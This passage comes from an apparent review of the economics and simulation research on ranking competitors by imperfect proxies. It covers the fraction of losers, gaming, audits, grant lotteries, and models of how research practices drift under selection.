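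Both columns depend on the distribution of luck. With a fixed stake, pressure is greatest where the density of luck is highest, which is the middle only if luck is symmetric and has a single peak. With a fixed purse, pressure follows the hazard rate, which is the density at the threshold divided by the share of competitors above it. The hazard rate of normal luck keeps rising, so effort is highest with a single winner. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, prove that for power-law luck, whose hazard rate falls, the best scheme pays everyone except the competitor in last place. In their example with ten competitors, the incentive is five times as strong with nine equal prizes as with one large prize. Under heavy-tailed luck the leaders are usually far apart, so a little extra effort rarely changes who comes first. If luck is symmetric, effort is highest when fewer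 than half the field win, whatever the tails.

The model also has an equilibrium, a state in which no competitor gains by changing its behaviour alone, only if luck varies enough. Suppose the prize is 1, effort e costs e²/2, c is 0.9 and luck has standard deviation σ. Each competitor would choose an effort of 0.18/σ, at a cost of 0.015/σ², for a 10% chance of the prize. If σ is below 0.39, this cost exceeds the expected prize, and each competitor would do better by making no effort. Lazear and Rosen similarly say that a contest between their two workers is feasible only if chance plays a significant part.

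### Work and gaming

Suppose a competitor's score is the sum of its work w, its gaming g and luck. Work has a cost of w²/2 and gaming has a cost of g², so gaming costs more than the same amount of work. If m is the pressure, the competitor increases each until its marginal cost equals m. The marginal costs are w for work and 2g for gaming, so w = m and g = m/2.

Changing c changes m, which scales work and gaming by the same factor. With the stake fixed at 1, work is 0.40 and gaming is 0.20 at c = 0.5, and they fall to 0.18 and 0.09 at c = 0.9. If each unit of gaming does k units of harm to the goal, the competition contributes m × (1 − k/2) to the goal. This contribution is positive at every value of c when k is below 2, so c changes the size of the effect but not its sign, as with selection on normally distributed traits.

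That result assumes that both costs are quadratic and that neither activity has a limit. Honest work usually has one, because people run out of hours. Suppose work can't exceed 0.8, k is 1, and the competitors share a fixed purse. At c = 0.5 they work 0.80 and game 0.40, so the goal gains 0.40. At c = 0.9 work is still 0.80 but gaming has risen to 0.88, so the goal loses 0.08. At c = 0.99 the loss is 0.53. Once work reaches its limit, more pressure only increases gaming, so a harsher threshold can make a useful competition harmful.

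Competitors may also face a barrier to starting to game, such as the risk to a clean conscience or the trouble of learning to fabricate data convincingly. In the unlimited version of the model, the best amount of gaming is worth m²/4 to the competitor. With a barrier of 0.02 and a fixed stake of 1, nobody games at c = 0.1 or c = 0.9, where gaming is worth 0.008, but everyone does at c = 0.5, where it is worth 0.04. With a fixed purse, everyone games at both 0.5 and 0.9. Gaming can therefore appear suddenly as c changes, whereas it grows smoothly in the basic model.

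The density formula is accurate only for small changes in the score, and large cheats follow a different pattern. The next table shows how much cheating raises one contestant's chance of winning when everyone else is honest. The size of the cheat is measured in standard deviations of luck.

| Size of the cheat | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

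The small cheat is most useful at c = 0.5, but the large one is most useful under a harsh threshold, even when the stake is fixed. A field with many losers may therefore have less petty gaming and more outright fraud.

### Audits and the cheating of others

Economists have modelled cheating in tournaments as a problem of enforcement. *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) models contestants who choose effort and cheating together. Audits deter cheating less as the fraction of losers rises, because disqualification takes away only a competitor's chance of winning, which is then smaller. If a caught cheater counts as a loser, the organisers must catch 6.5% of cheaters at c = 0.1 to make the cheat worth half a standard deviation not worthwhile, 28% at c = 0.5 and 54% at c = 0.9. Raising the stake doesn't change these figures, since it raises the gain and the loss equally. A punishment from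 outside the contest, such as a fine or a ban from the profession, would reduce them.

Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, study competitors who start from different positions. They find that the leading player has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the trailing player has more when audits are common. Frequent audits deter the leader more because the leader has more to lose from an audit. Stowe and Gilpatric also find that correlated audits deter cheating more effectively than independent ones.

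*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) shows that a contest can have more than one equilibrium, because whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on how many others cheat. Which equilibria exist also depends on the fraction of losers, c. Suppose the half-deviation cheat costs 9% of the stake and there are no audits. At c = 0.1, a lone cheat gains only 6 percentage points, so an honest field stays honest. But if everyone else cheats, the threshold rises, an honest laboratory's chance of survival falls from 90% to 78%, and joining in is worth 12 points. Universal honesty and universal cheating are therefore both stable. At c = 0.9, a lone cheat gains 12 points but the last to join gains only 6, so some competitors cheat and others don't. A lenient threshold can thus prevent gaming altogether, but if gaming becomes normal, competitors keep doing it for fear of being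 left behind.

Curry and Mongrain suggest giving first prize to the best performer who did not cheat, which makes multiple equilibria less of a problem. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* (Gilpatric and Reiser, 2017) uses a two-player model to show that banning every kind of misconduct may not minimise the amount of misconduct.

### Sabotage

The temptation to harm rivals may explain why personnel managers favour small differences in pay. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that when rewards depend on relative performance, a smaller gap between winners' and losers' pay reduces uncooperative behaviour. A smaller gap also weakens the incentive to work, so the best gap balances the two effects. Lazear concludes that some pay compression is efficient among people who compete with one another.

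The number of competitors probably affects sabotage more than the fraction of losers does. Only differences between scores affect the ranking, so a competitor gains as much from lowering every rival's score by one point as from raising its own by one. Among N equal competitors, lowering one rival's score by one point brings 1/(N − 1) of that benefit. Sabotage is thus as effective as honest effort when there are two competitors, but only about a hundredth as effective when there are 100, unless one act can harm many rivals or a competitor knows who is next to it at the threshold.

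### Taking risks

A competitor may be able to make its score more variable without changing the average. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) illustrates this choice with the entrants in the Rainhill Trials, which the Liverpool and Manchester railway held in 1829 to choose a locomotive design. *Cycloped* was predictable because a horse powered it, while *Novelty* might have been extraordinarily powerful or failed completely. The winner, *Rocket*, combined several recent innovations.

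Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, show that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half the contestants win and a safer one is better when more than half do. Suppose that one laboratory doubles the spread of its scores. When 90% of contestants lose (c = 0.9), it then needs a score only 0.64 of its new standard deviations above average, instead of 1.28, so its chance of winning rises from 10% to 26%. At c = 0.1, the same change lowers its chance from 90% to 74%, because it has more very bad years. At c = 0.5, its chance stays at 50%. Gaba and colleagues also find that a contestant does better by differing from the others when few win and by imitating them when many do.

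These remain the best strategies when everyone can use them. But if all the laboratories double their spread at c = 0.9, each again has a 10% chance of winning. The density at the threshold halves, which weakens the incentive to work. Luck also accounts for more of the ranking and of the winners' lead, so laboratories that copy the winners gain less of that lead.

Risk-taking also limits how well a harsh threshold can identify talent. In *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018), contestants can choose any gamble whose average equals their ability. A contestant with half the ability of a strong rival can copy that rival's performance half the time and score zero otherwise, so it wins at least half as often. If half the contestants are strong and the other half are weak in this sense, at least a third of the winners will be weak, however few winners there are. Fang and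 Noe find that when places are scarce enough, an organiser can approve more candidates than there are places and draw lots among them without lowering the quality of the winners. The lower bar makes gambling less attractive, which offsets the loss from selecting less strictly.

### Discouragement

The discouragement effect appears when competitors differ in ability. Suppose one laboratory's typical score is one standard deviation of luck below everyone else's. At c = 0.9, the density of its luck at the threshold is 0.03, compared with 0.18 for an average laboratory and 0.38 for one that is equally far above average, so the weak laboratory gains little from extra work. At c = 0.1, the density is 0.38 for the weak laboratory and 0.03 for the strong one, which is almost certain to survive anyway. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, similarly conclude that in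 contests of three or more players, stronger players work harder than weaker ones when the winner takes all, and less hard when only the last player gets nothing.

A discouraged competitor may still cheat. At c = 0.9, the weak laboratory has about a 1% chance of winning, and a cheat worth two standard deviations would raise that to 39%. If the only penalty is disqualification, the laboratory risks only its 1% chance by cheating.

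Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust theoretical basis for the view that unequal ability must reduce total effort in one-off contests. In one broad class of models, differences in ability can either raise or lower total effort. Many economists infer that such differences must lower it, and recommend contests among equals.

### Do harsh contests make people work harder?

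Economists disagree about whether concentrating prizes on a few winners increases effort, even when competitors are equal. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, conclude that concentrating prizes always reduces effort when effort costs are convex, meaning that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. They argue that softer grading curves or promotion systems with weaker incentives can both reduce inequality and increase output.

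The model has a fixed purse and no luck, so the highest effort always wins. Contestants must therefore randomise their effort, because a rival could narrowly beat any known level. Competition also drives their average profit to zero, so the average cost of effort equals the average prize. Suppose three contestants compete for a purse of 1 and effort x costs x². If the winner takes everything, equilibrium effort is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.50. If the top two get half each, effort ranges from 0 to 0.71 and averages 0.56. The average cost is one third in both cases, but the single prize produces less effort on average because it leads contestants to mix very low efforts with very high ones, which cost disproportionately more when costs are convex.

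Kim and colleagues let contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how much effort to make, and conclude that a single prize maximises average effort. Contestants can make a fixed effort and take risks with the result, so they don't need to vary their effort to be unpredictable. If costs are convex throughout, however, this means that the choice of prize scheme doesn't affect effort. In the three-person example, contestants choose an effort of 0.41 whether there is one prize or two. A single prize is strictly better only if costs are concave over at least part of the relevant range. Kim and colleagues also note that if taking risks is slightly costly, a single prize becomes the worst scheme for convex costs, as in the model without risk. If avoiding risk is costly instead, a single prize becomes strictly the best.

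Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, study contestants who have private knowledge of their own abilities. They prove that a single prize is best for encouraging effort if costs are linear or concave. Other ways of making prizes more unequal can increase or reduce effort. With two types of contestant and linear costs, greater inequality always encourages effort if able contestants are common enough, but if they are rare enough, it discourages effort unless the prize money is moved to the top prize.

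The disagreement is mostly about assumptions on how much luck there is, who controls it, and how quickly extra effort gets harder, all of which could be checked in a particular competition. When the total purse is fixed and luck is substantial, normally distributed and outside anyone's control, the density formula favours few winners, even if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. None of these results applies directly to a fixed stake, where fewer winners also means less prize money in total. In all of them, "effort" means whatever raises the score, and if some of that is gaming, a scheme that maximises effort may be a bad one.

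### Grant paylines and lotteries

In competitions for research funding, most of the effort has little value to the organiser. Funders want good research, but applicants compete by writing proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey of leading American universities which found that academic staff spend 19% of their available research time on proposals.

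Gross and Bergstrom model a large field of scientists whose ideas differ in value. A strong proposal takes more effort to write than a weak one, but a good idea reduces that effort, so a proposal's strength gives some information about the idea's value. Writing also sharpens ideas, and in the model this benefit offsets a third of the effort. The payline is the share of applicants who get funded, or 1 − c. If reviewers judge perfectly, everyone above the payline writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough that matching it isn't worth the effort for anyone below, and those below don't apply.

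Their formulas give the following averages per funded project. The last column adds a private reward, such as promotion, that is worth 0.25 to each winner but has no scientific value.

| Payline | Value of the research | Value lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain with private reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

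A lower payline picks better projects, but the effort spent competing rises faster than their quality. As the payline approaches a single award, the wasted effort cancels out the entire value of the research. At the two lower paylines, with private rewards included, science would be better off without the programme. Gross and Bergstrom chose illustrative parameters and did not fit them to data, so the exact payline at which a programme becomes harmful means little. Under perfect review, however, the gain disappears at very low paylines regardless of the parameters.

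Imperfect review helps at low paylines. If reviewers can't tell the best proposals apart, researchers gain less from polishing theirs, and even a competition for a single grant can leave science better off.

A partial lottery makes deliberate use of the same effect and lets a funder with little money set a lenient threshold. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and a random draw determines which of those get money. In the model, the return on applicants' effort depends only on how many proposals qualify. If 45% qualify and 15% receive grants, each applicant's expected prize is a third of what it would be if all qualifiers won, so applicants spend a third as much on their proposals. The programme is then as efficient as a competition with a 45% payline. However, the average funded project is worth less, 0.66 instead of 0.81.

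Some evidence suggests that the size of the prize and the number of winners drive how much effort applicants put in. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form, and Gross and Bergstrom report that researchers then spent more time on their proposals. They call this an anecdote, and they knew of no data comparing lotteries with ordinary competitions.

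In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to run such a lottery, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025). Larger agencies, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had considered the idea but not adopted it. A German funding line instead held its lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) links this change to a lower estimated economic cost and a larger share of women.

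## Simulations of populations ranked on an imperfect measure

A computer simulation can follow a population through thousands of rounds and include both choice, which the breeders' formulas leave out, and copying, which contest theory leaves out. The best-known simulation of competition on a flawed measure includes only copying, which makes it a useful place to start.

### Laboratories that copy the most productive

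*The natural selection of bad science* simulates 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A laboratory publishes every positive result on a new hypothesis and none of the negative ones. Its methods have a power, W, which is the probability of detecting a true effect, and an effort, e, which measures care on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down. In each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), and a false hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e). At a power of 0.8, these formulas give the following values.

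| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 12% |

The most careless laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes slightly more true findings, 0.08 per step compared with 0.05, but its false findings outnumber its true ones seven to one.

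At the end of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and opens a new laboratory, which copies the methods of whichever of the ten has earned the most from its publications so far, with occasional small random changes. This copying rule is tournament selection with ten competitors, which has the same intensity as truncation with about 84% losers. Selection on methods is weaker than that, because earnings add up over a laboratory's life and an old laboratory can beat a more productive young one. Closure depends only on age, and no laboratory closes for publishing too little, so all the selection comes from the copying rule.

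Smaldino and McElreath ran each version 50 times for a million steps. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, so every study gave a positive result. They consider this unrealistic because reviewers can check at least some aspects of power. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell until false discoveries dominated the literature.

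As in the earlier example of quick and careful laboratories, no laboratory in the simulation cheats or changes its methods in response to a reward. Smaldino and McElreath say that deliberate imitation of successful laboratories would only speed up the decline.

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times what a paper had earned if it failed to replicate. To find out why, they compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a version without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories earned more on average, but the highest earners were careless laboratories that had escaped detection by luck. A newcomer that copies the best of ten will often copy one of these. In contest theory, risky behaviour has the same advantage when few competitors win.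 If newcomers could copy any laboratory outside the bottom tenth, average earnings would matter more and replication might work better, but Smaldino and McElreath did not simulate such a rule.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. Most results matched, and two sets of final values agreed to within 1%. They also found a coding error that had prevented a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting what it did. In the corrected version, laboratories replicate more and more until, after about 730,000 steps, nearly all studies are replications. Then they stop replicating. Journals in the simulation accept every replication, whatever the result, but a replication earns half as much credit as a new finding. Careful new research yields a paper only one time in eight, so replication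 earns more credit at first. Replication also requires no care, so effort falls. Once new research is careless enough to yield a paper two times in three, it earns more credit than replication, and laboratories return to it. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledged the error. The original conclusion stands, and the corrected run arguably strengthens it, since replication itself became a way to earn publication credit without careful work.

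Smaldino and McElreath call their picture somewhat pessimistic. They expect it to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less careful work is faster, but they did not test every parameter. They also point out that many hiring committees look at more than the number of papers. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens conclude that less publication bias, better peer review and partly random funding can slow the decline even while laboratories compete on output.

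### Practices as directions

The simulated laboratories cannot value reliability. Braganza considered this the model's main gap and built a simulation in which 100 agents value the goal, choose how hard to work and copy each other's practices.

Each agent's work is an arrow on a plane. Its length is the agent's effort, e, which here simply means hard work. Its direction is the agent's practice. The practice angle, θ, measures how far the arrow points away from the proxy axis. A second axis represents the goal, and the goal angle, γ, separates the two axes. An agent's contribution to each is the length of the arrow's shadow on that axis:

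proxy = e × cos θ

goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

An agent with θ = 0 is fully proxy-oriented, and one with θ = γ is fully goal-oriented. If γ is 0°, the proxy is perfect. At 90°, fully proxy-oriented effort contributes nothing to the goal, and beyond 90° it harms the goal. Braganza mostly used 45°, where a unit of fully proxy-oriented effort contributes 0.71 units to the goal.

An effort of e costs an agent e²/t, where t is its talent, usually close to 10. If γ = 45° and talent and the survival threshold are both 10, a fully proxy-oriented agent needs an effort of 10 to reach the threshold, which costs 100/10 = 10. A fully goal-oriented agent needs an effort of 10/cos 45° = 14.1, which costs 200/10 = 20. At the threshold, the goal-oriented agent contributes twice as much to the goal (14.1 compared with 7.1), but its effort cost is also twice as high.

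### The threshold as an incentive

An agent chooses its effort to maximise

g × goal + prospect − e²/t

Here g is the agent's intrinsic motivation, the value it places on a unit of the goal for its own sake. The prospect is the value it places on its position in the ranking. Braganza took the formula for the prospect from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. An agent that beats the threshold by d points has a prospect of d^0.88, and one that misses it by d points has a prospect of −2.25 × d^0.88. Beating the threshold by 5 points is worth 4.1, and missing it by 5 is worth −9.3. The curve is steepest at the threshold and flattens on both sides, so an agent far below the threshold gains less from each extra point than one just below it.

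The flattening is mild, but it can make a goal-oriented agent give up. The next table shows the best choice at two fixed thresholds for two agents with talent 10 and no intrinsic motivation (g = 0).

| Threshold | Proxy-oriented agent (θ = 0°): effort | Contribution to goal | Goal-oriented agent (θ = 45°): effort | Contribution to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

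At the low threshold, the goal-oriented agent works harder to keep up, which advances the goal. At the high threshold, it is better off falling short, and so contributes less to the goal than its proxy-oriented rival. Braganza found the same reversal in the full simulation, where the agents with the most goal-oriented practices were among the hardest workers at c = 0.1 and among the least motivated at c = 0.9.

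### Removal and copying

In each time step, the agents first take turns in random order. Each one looks at the current scores, considers ten changes to its effort, from −10 to +10, and makes the best one if it is better than no change. Then the program removes each agent below the threshold with probability p, usually 0.1. A randomly chosen winner passes its practice angle to the replacement, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2°. The replacement's talent is drawn afresh. Talented agents tend to survive but can't pass on their talent, while proxy orientation accumulates from one generation to the next.

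### Results after 100 and 10,000 steps

Braganza started the agents at random angles between 0° and 45°, set g to 0 and ran the simulation ten times at each level of c. After 100 steps, average proxy and goal scores were both highest when c was about 0.6. Agents had little reason to work when c was lower, and more and more of them gave up as it rose above that level.

With selection switched off (p = 0), the best c was about 0.7. The peak therefore comes mainly from effort, and selection lowers the best c by only about 0.1. In contest theory's formula for a fixed stake, pressure peaks at c = 0.5, but that peak depends on luck, and the scores in Braganza's simulation involve no luck. A peak near the middle therefore has two possible explanations, and finding such a peak in a real competition would not show which explanation applies.

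Most agents who stayed in contention ended up scoring just above the threshold. Some talented, goal-oriented agents were losing even though they contributed more to the goal than many winners. Average utility fell as c rose and was negative at c = 0.9. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because at that level nine agents in ten are below the threshold however hard they all work.

With a worse proxy, an organiser who looks only at scores sets too harsh a threshold. At γ = 90°, the proxy score peaked at a c of about 0.6, but performance on the goal peaked at a much lower c. Such an organiser can also misjudge the effect of intrinsic motivation. When γ was above 90°, giving agents some intrinsic motivation could lower their proxy scores while improving their performance on the goal.

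Braganza then set g to 1 and γ to 45° and ran the simulation for 10,000 steps. The best c was about 0.2. This is hard to compare with the earlier 0.6, because the two sets of runs differ in g as well as in length. Agents who care about the goal will work even when almost everyone is safe, which may account for part of the shift.

### How fast practices drift

Practices moved towards the proxy at every level of competition, and faster when c was higher. The reason is easiest to see if all agents make the same effort. The program then replaces a share c × p of them in each step, so the average angle changes by

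c × p × (winners' average angle − losers' average angle)

As in the breeders' calculation, this equals p times the winners' deviation from the population average. If angles and scores are jointly normal with correlation r, and σ is the standard deviation of the angles, this becomes

expected drift per step = p × i(c) × r × σ

where i(c) is the selection intensity. The correlation is negative, because a larger angle means a lower score. Random copying errors average out to zero.

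Braganza's agents start with angles spread evenly from 0° to 45°, so the average angles of winners and losers differ by 22.5° at every c. With p = 0.1, the first step moves the overall average by 0.2° at c = 0.1, 1.1° at c = 0.5 and 2.0° at c = 0.9. Each replacement has the same effect, so the average moves further at higher c only because more agents are replaced. If p were lowered to keep the number of removals constant, the first step's drift would be the same at every c. Braganza also attributes the faster drift to the number of removals.

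Variable effort loosens the relationship. At a low c, goal-oriented agents work harder to stay above the threshold, so their scores reveal little about their practices and selection has less to act on. At a high c, they give up and their scores fall well behind. Drift at high c should therefore be somewhat faster than the number of removals alone would imply.

### Where the drift stops

With g = 1, the average angle fell and then settled at a similar level for every c. That level depended mainly on γ and g, while c and p affected how soon the population reached it.

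The reason is easier to see in a simplified version where each extra point of score is worth 1 to an agent, regardless of the threshold. If g = 1, γ = 45° and talent = 10, an agent chooses an effort of 5 × (cos θ + cos(45° − θ)).

| Practice angle, θ | Effort | Proxy score | Contribution to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

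An agent at 11.25° scores higher than the fully proxy-oriented agent and all others. The fully proxy-oriented agent's work does less for the goal it cares about, so it works less, and it loses more points this way than it gains from its efficient practice. A harsher threshold turns more agents into losers but doesn't change which practice scores highest, so selection moves the population towards the same angle at every c.

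Agents free to choose their practice would prefer a different angle. In the simplified version they would be best off at 22.5°, exactly twice the angle that selection favours. The factor of two holds for any γ and g. If each point of score is worth 1, the angle agents prefer, ψ, satisfies

tan ψ = g sin γ / (1 + g cos γ)

and the highest score is at ψ/2. This agrees well with the full simulation, in which the resting angle roughly doubled when Braganza let agents choose their practices.

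Braganza calls the resting state "lock-in". The agents value the goal and know that they contribute little to it, yet the system stays where it is. In the simplified version, every agent at 11.25° would rather work at 22.5°, but any agent that did would score lower and be more likely to lose its place.

The abstract of the preprint's October 2019 version describes an equilibrium level of corruption that depends on the quality of the proxy and on intrinsic motivation. That result is less bleak than the preprint's title, *the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, which Braganza replaced before publication. Some drift away from a fully goal-oriented practice is still inevitable with any imperfect proxy, because in the simplified version of the model even unlimited motivation leaves the resting angle at half of γ. The drift is complete only when g is zero, as it effectively is for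 Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories.

Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this showed no trend over the period. Braganza argues that such data fit a system that settles before becoming fully oriented to the proxy better than one that declines endlessly. The data are inconclusive, because power could also have reached its practical minimum before 1960.

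The brake depends on caring about the goal making agents work more in total, an assumption that may often be false. If everyone already works as many hours as they can, effort is fixed and the score, e × cos θ, is highest at θ = 0 however much anyone cares. Selection would then push practices all the way to the proxy. Smaldino and McElreath's result is probably the better guide for a profession whose members already work at their limit. Braganza also gives every agent the same g, so the simulation can't show whether competition removes the people who care most.

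### Which results survive changes to the simulation

Braganza varied one parameter at a time and then changed parts of the design.

| Change | What it removes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Step function: every winner gets 1 and every loser gets −1 | The effect of distance from the threshold | Less effort overall, but the parameters had the same effects |
| Agents choose their practices | Dependence on inherited practices | Practices settled almost at once, and c, p and copying errors hardly mattered |
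| Proportional selection: winners reproduce in proportion to score and replace random agents | The greater risk of removal below the threshold | All the main results remained |
| Proportional selection with linear utility | Discouragement as well | The best intermediate c disappeared, but the brake and the faster drift at high c remained |

The last change, to linear utility, is the most informative. An extra point is then worth the same wherever the threshold is, so c no longer affects how hard agents work. The peak at 0.6 disappears, which shows that it depends on the curved prospect function. Readers who doubt that laboratories or companies respond to losses as individuals do have little reason to trust that number. The brake is the more robust result because it doesn't depend on the curve.

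With the step function, an agent without intrinsic motivation gains 2 units of utility by crossing the threshold, so at talent 10 it never makes an effort above 4.5. This explains the lower output.

Copying errors had little effect when the starting population already had a wide range of practices. When Braganza started every agent at 45° and turned off copying errors, practices never changed because there was no variation to select from. In a field where everyone starts out honest, how quickly people invent new ways to game the measure may matter more than the threshold.

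### Three effects of one parameter

In Braganza's simulation, the fraction of losers, c, sets the score that agents aim for, determines which agents may reproduce, and multiplies the number of removals. When a result changes with c, any of these three effects could be responsible.

The variants separate them only partly. Switching selection off isolates the effect on effort, and the peak at 0.7 shows that this effect is large. Proportional selection with linear utility removes the effect on effort, and practices still drift faster at high c. But c still sets the number of removals in that version, and Braganza did not hold this number constant while varying c. An easy test would be to vary c while keeping c × p at 0.09, so that about nine agents leave in every step. Any remaining difference in drift would then come from who leaves, who reproduces and how hard each agent works. The calculation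 for equal effort suggests that this difference would be small at first. Until somebody runs the test, the faster corruption under more competition could be little more than an effect of higher turnover.

Another weakness is that the simulation has only one goal axis. Each practice affects the proxy and the goal in a fixed ratio, regardless of effort. At γ = 45°, no practice between the two axes harms the goal, so the simulation can't include both harmless padding and harmful fabrication. It also can't include a rare practice that yields an enormous score, the case in which the mathematics of heavy tails predicts the worst results from a harsh threshold. Real goals usually have several parts. *The sterile society*, which builds on Braganza's theory, argues that competitive systems rely on proxies because pursuing a goal with many dimensions directly often takes too many resources.

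Setting γ to 45° also limits how much practices can matter. A unit of effort contributes 0.92 to the goal at the average starting angle of 22.5° and 0.71 at 0°. If effort stays the same, complete corruption therefore reduces the contribution to the goal by less than a quarter, whereas with γ = 90° it would reduce it to zero. As a result, most of the variation in Braganza's main results comes from effort.

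Braganza did not fit the simulation to data, but it reproduced two patterns from laboratory contests that Braganza had not considered when designing it: discouragement among competitors who are far behind, and a split between people who try hard and people who barely try. These patterns support the simulation's account of effort. They don't test its account of how practices spread, and they give no reason to take 0.6 or 0.2 as a target for a real competition.

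### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues, including Braganza, later proposed that the same mechanism operates in economics, ecology and the brain. In their account, a regulator (anything that steers a system towards a goal) rewards or selects agents based on a proxy. This creates pressure towards what they call proxy failure, where the proxy partly or completely diverges from the goal. The pressure arises when the score has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal equally well.

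Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents started rat farms. A proxy can also fail without anyone scheming. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, mothers evolved to require more of it, and human embryos now produce enormous amounts.

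John and colleagues call such an arms race a proxy treadmill and consider proxy inflation a natural result wherever agents need a high score relative to others. In the laboratory example, the percentile threshold rose this way when everyone split their studies. They add that an inflated proxy can still be informative, for example when better competitors can produce more of the signal.

This account doesn't explicitly include the fraction of losers. The nearest equivalent is the size of the stakes, which John and colleagues say many writers expect to increase the pressure. Their point that selection also acts on the regulator is more useful here. A company that pays its sales staff for the number of calls they make will lose money if the calls don't produce sales, so competition between companies limits how bad its internal measures can become. The ranking of a whole field, such as academic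 science, faces no similar competition. Braganza's simulation has no selection among rankings either, so the only restraint is the agents' own motivation.

John and colleagues acknowledge that the unified mechanism has no formal model and that they don't know how the existing models in different fields relate to one another. They also say their hypothesis that proxies diverge more in more complex systems is untested. Their many examples show that proxy failure is widespread but can't show how it varies with the harshness of a threshold.

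In the 20 commentaries published with the article, some commentators disputed its examples, arguing that runaway sexual selection and the race of newborn marsupials to reach a teat are not proxy failures. Others pointed out that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies, but feedback doesn't make them fail, possibly because the regulator and the agents have the same goals. If that is right, a shared goal might protect a competition from proxy failure. But the agents in Braganza's simulation share the goal and their practices still drift, which suggests that the protection would be incomplete.

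In a commentary published with John and colleagues' paper, the psychiatrist George Ainslie questions how to tell proxies from goals. Addiction and healthy choice use the same reward process in the brain, so in his view an addictive proxy differs from an ordinary goal only in that the person's preference for it is temporary. Rankings have a similar problem, because organisers who can describe the goal only by pointing to the score can't tell gaming from success.

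*Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) accepts the unified account and offers a practical remedy for its field. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, thinks the account doesn't go far enough. He describes different players in academia reinforcing each other's proxy failures, outsiders exploiting the players' dependence on proxies, and "predatory proxies" that destroy the goal. Braganza's simulation can't represent any of these, because it has one kind of competitor, no outsiders and a goal that never changes.

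## Laboratory experiments with people

In simulations, the programmer decides how agents respond to a threshold. Economists have tested how people respond, mostly by giving students a tedious task or an abstract choice and paying them by rank. The losers earn less but stay in the experiment, and no newcomers copy the winners' methods, so the results concern incentives rather than selection. Most experiments compare a contest with no contest. Only a few vary the fraction of losers, and those often change something else at the same time.

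### Changing the number of winners

In *How many winners are good to have?*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) varied the number of competitors and the share of them who won. Participants could put effort into productive work or into sabotage. The underlying model predicts that neither group size nor the share of winners affects either activity.

That prediction depends on how luck is distributed. If all amounts of luck between −60 and +60 are equally likely, one more point of output raises a competitor's chance of winning by 1/120, wherever the threshold lies. The peak at c = 0.5 that a bell curve produces therefore disappears.

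Participants did sabotage each other, and group size made virtually no difference. But productive effort peaked when the numbers of winners and losers were balanced, which the model did not predict. Discouragement might explain this peak, as it does in Braganza's simulation.

Total prize money in this experiment rose with the number of winners, so the fraction of losers was not the only thing that changed. The higher total pay probably doesn't explain the peak in effort. If it had made people work harder, effort should have been greatest when nearly everyone won.

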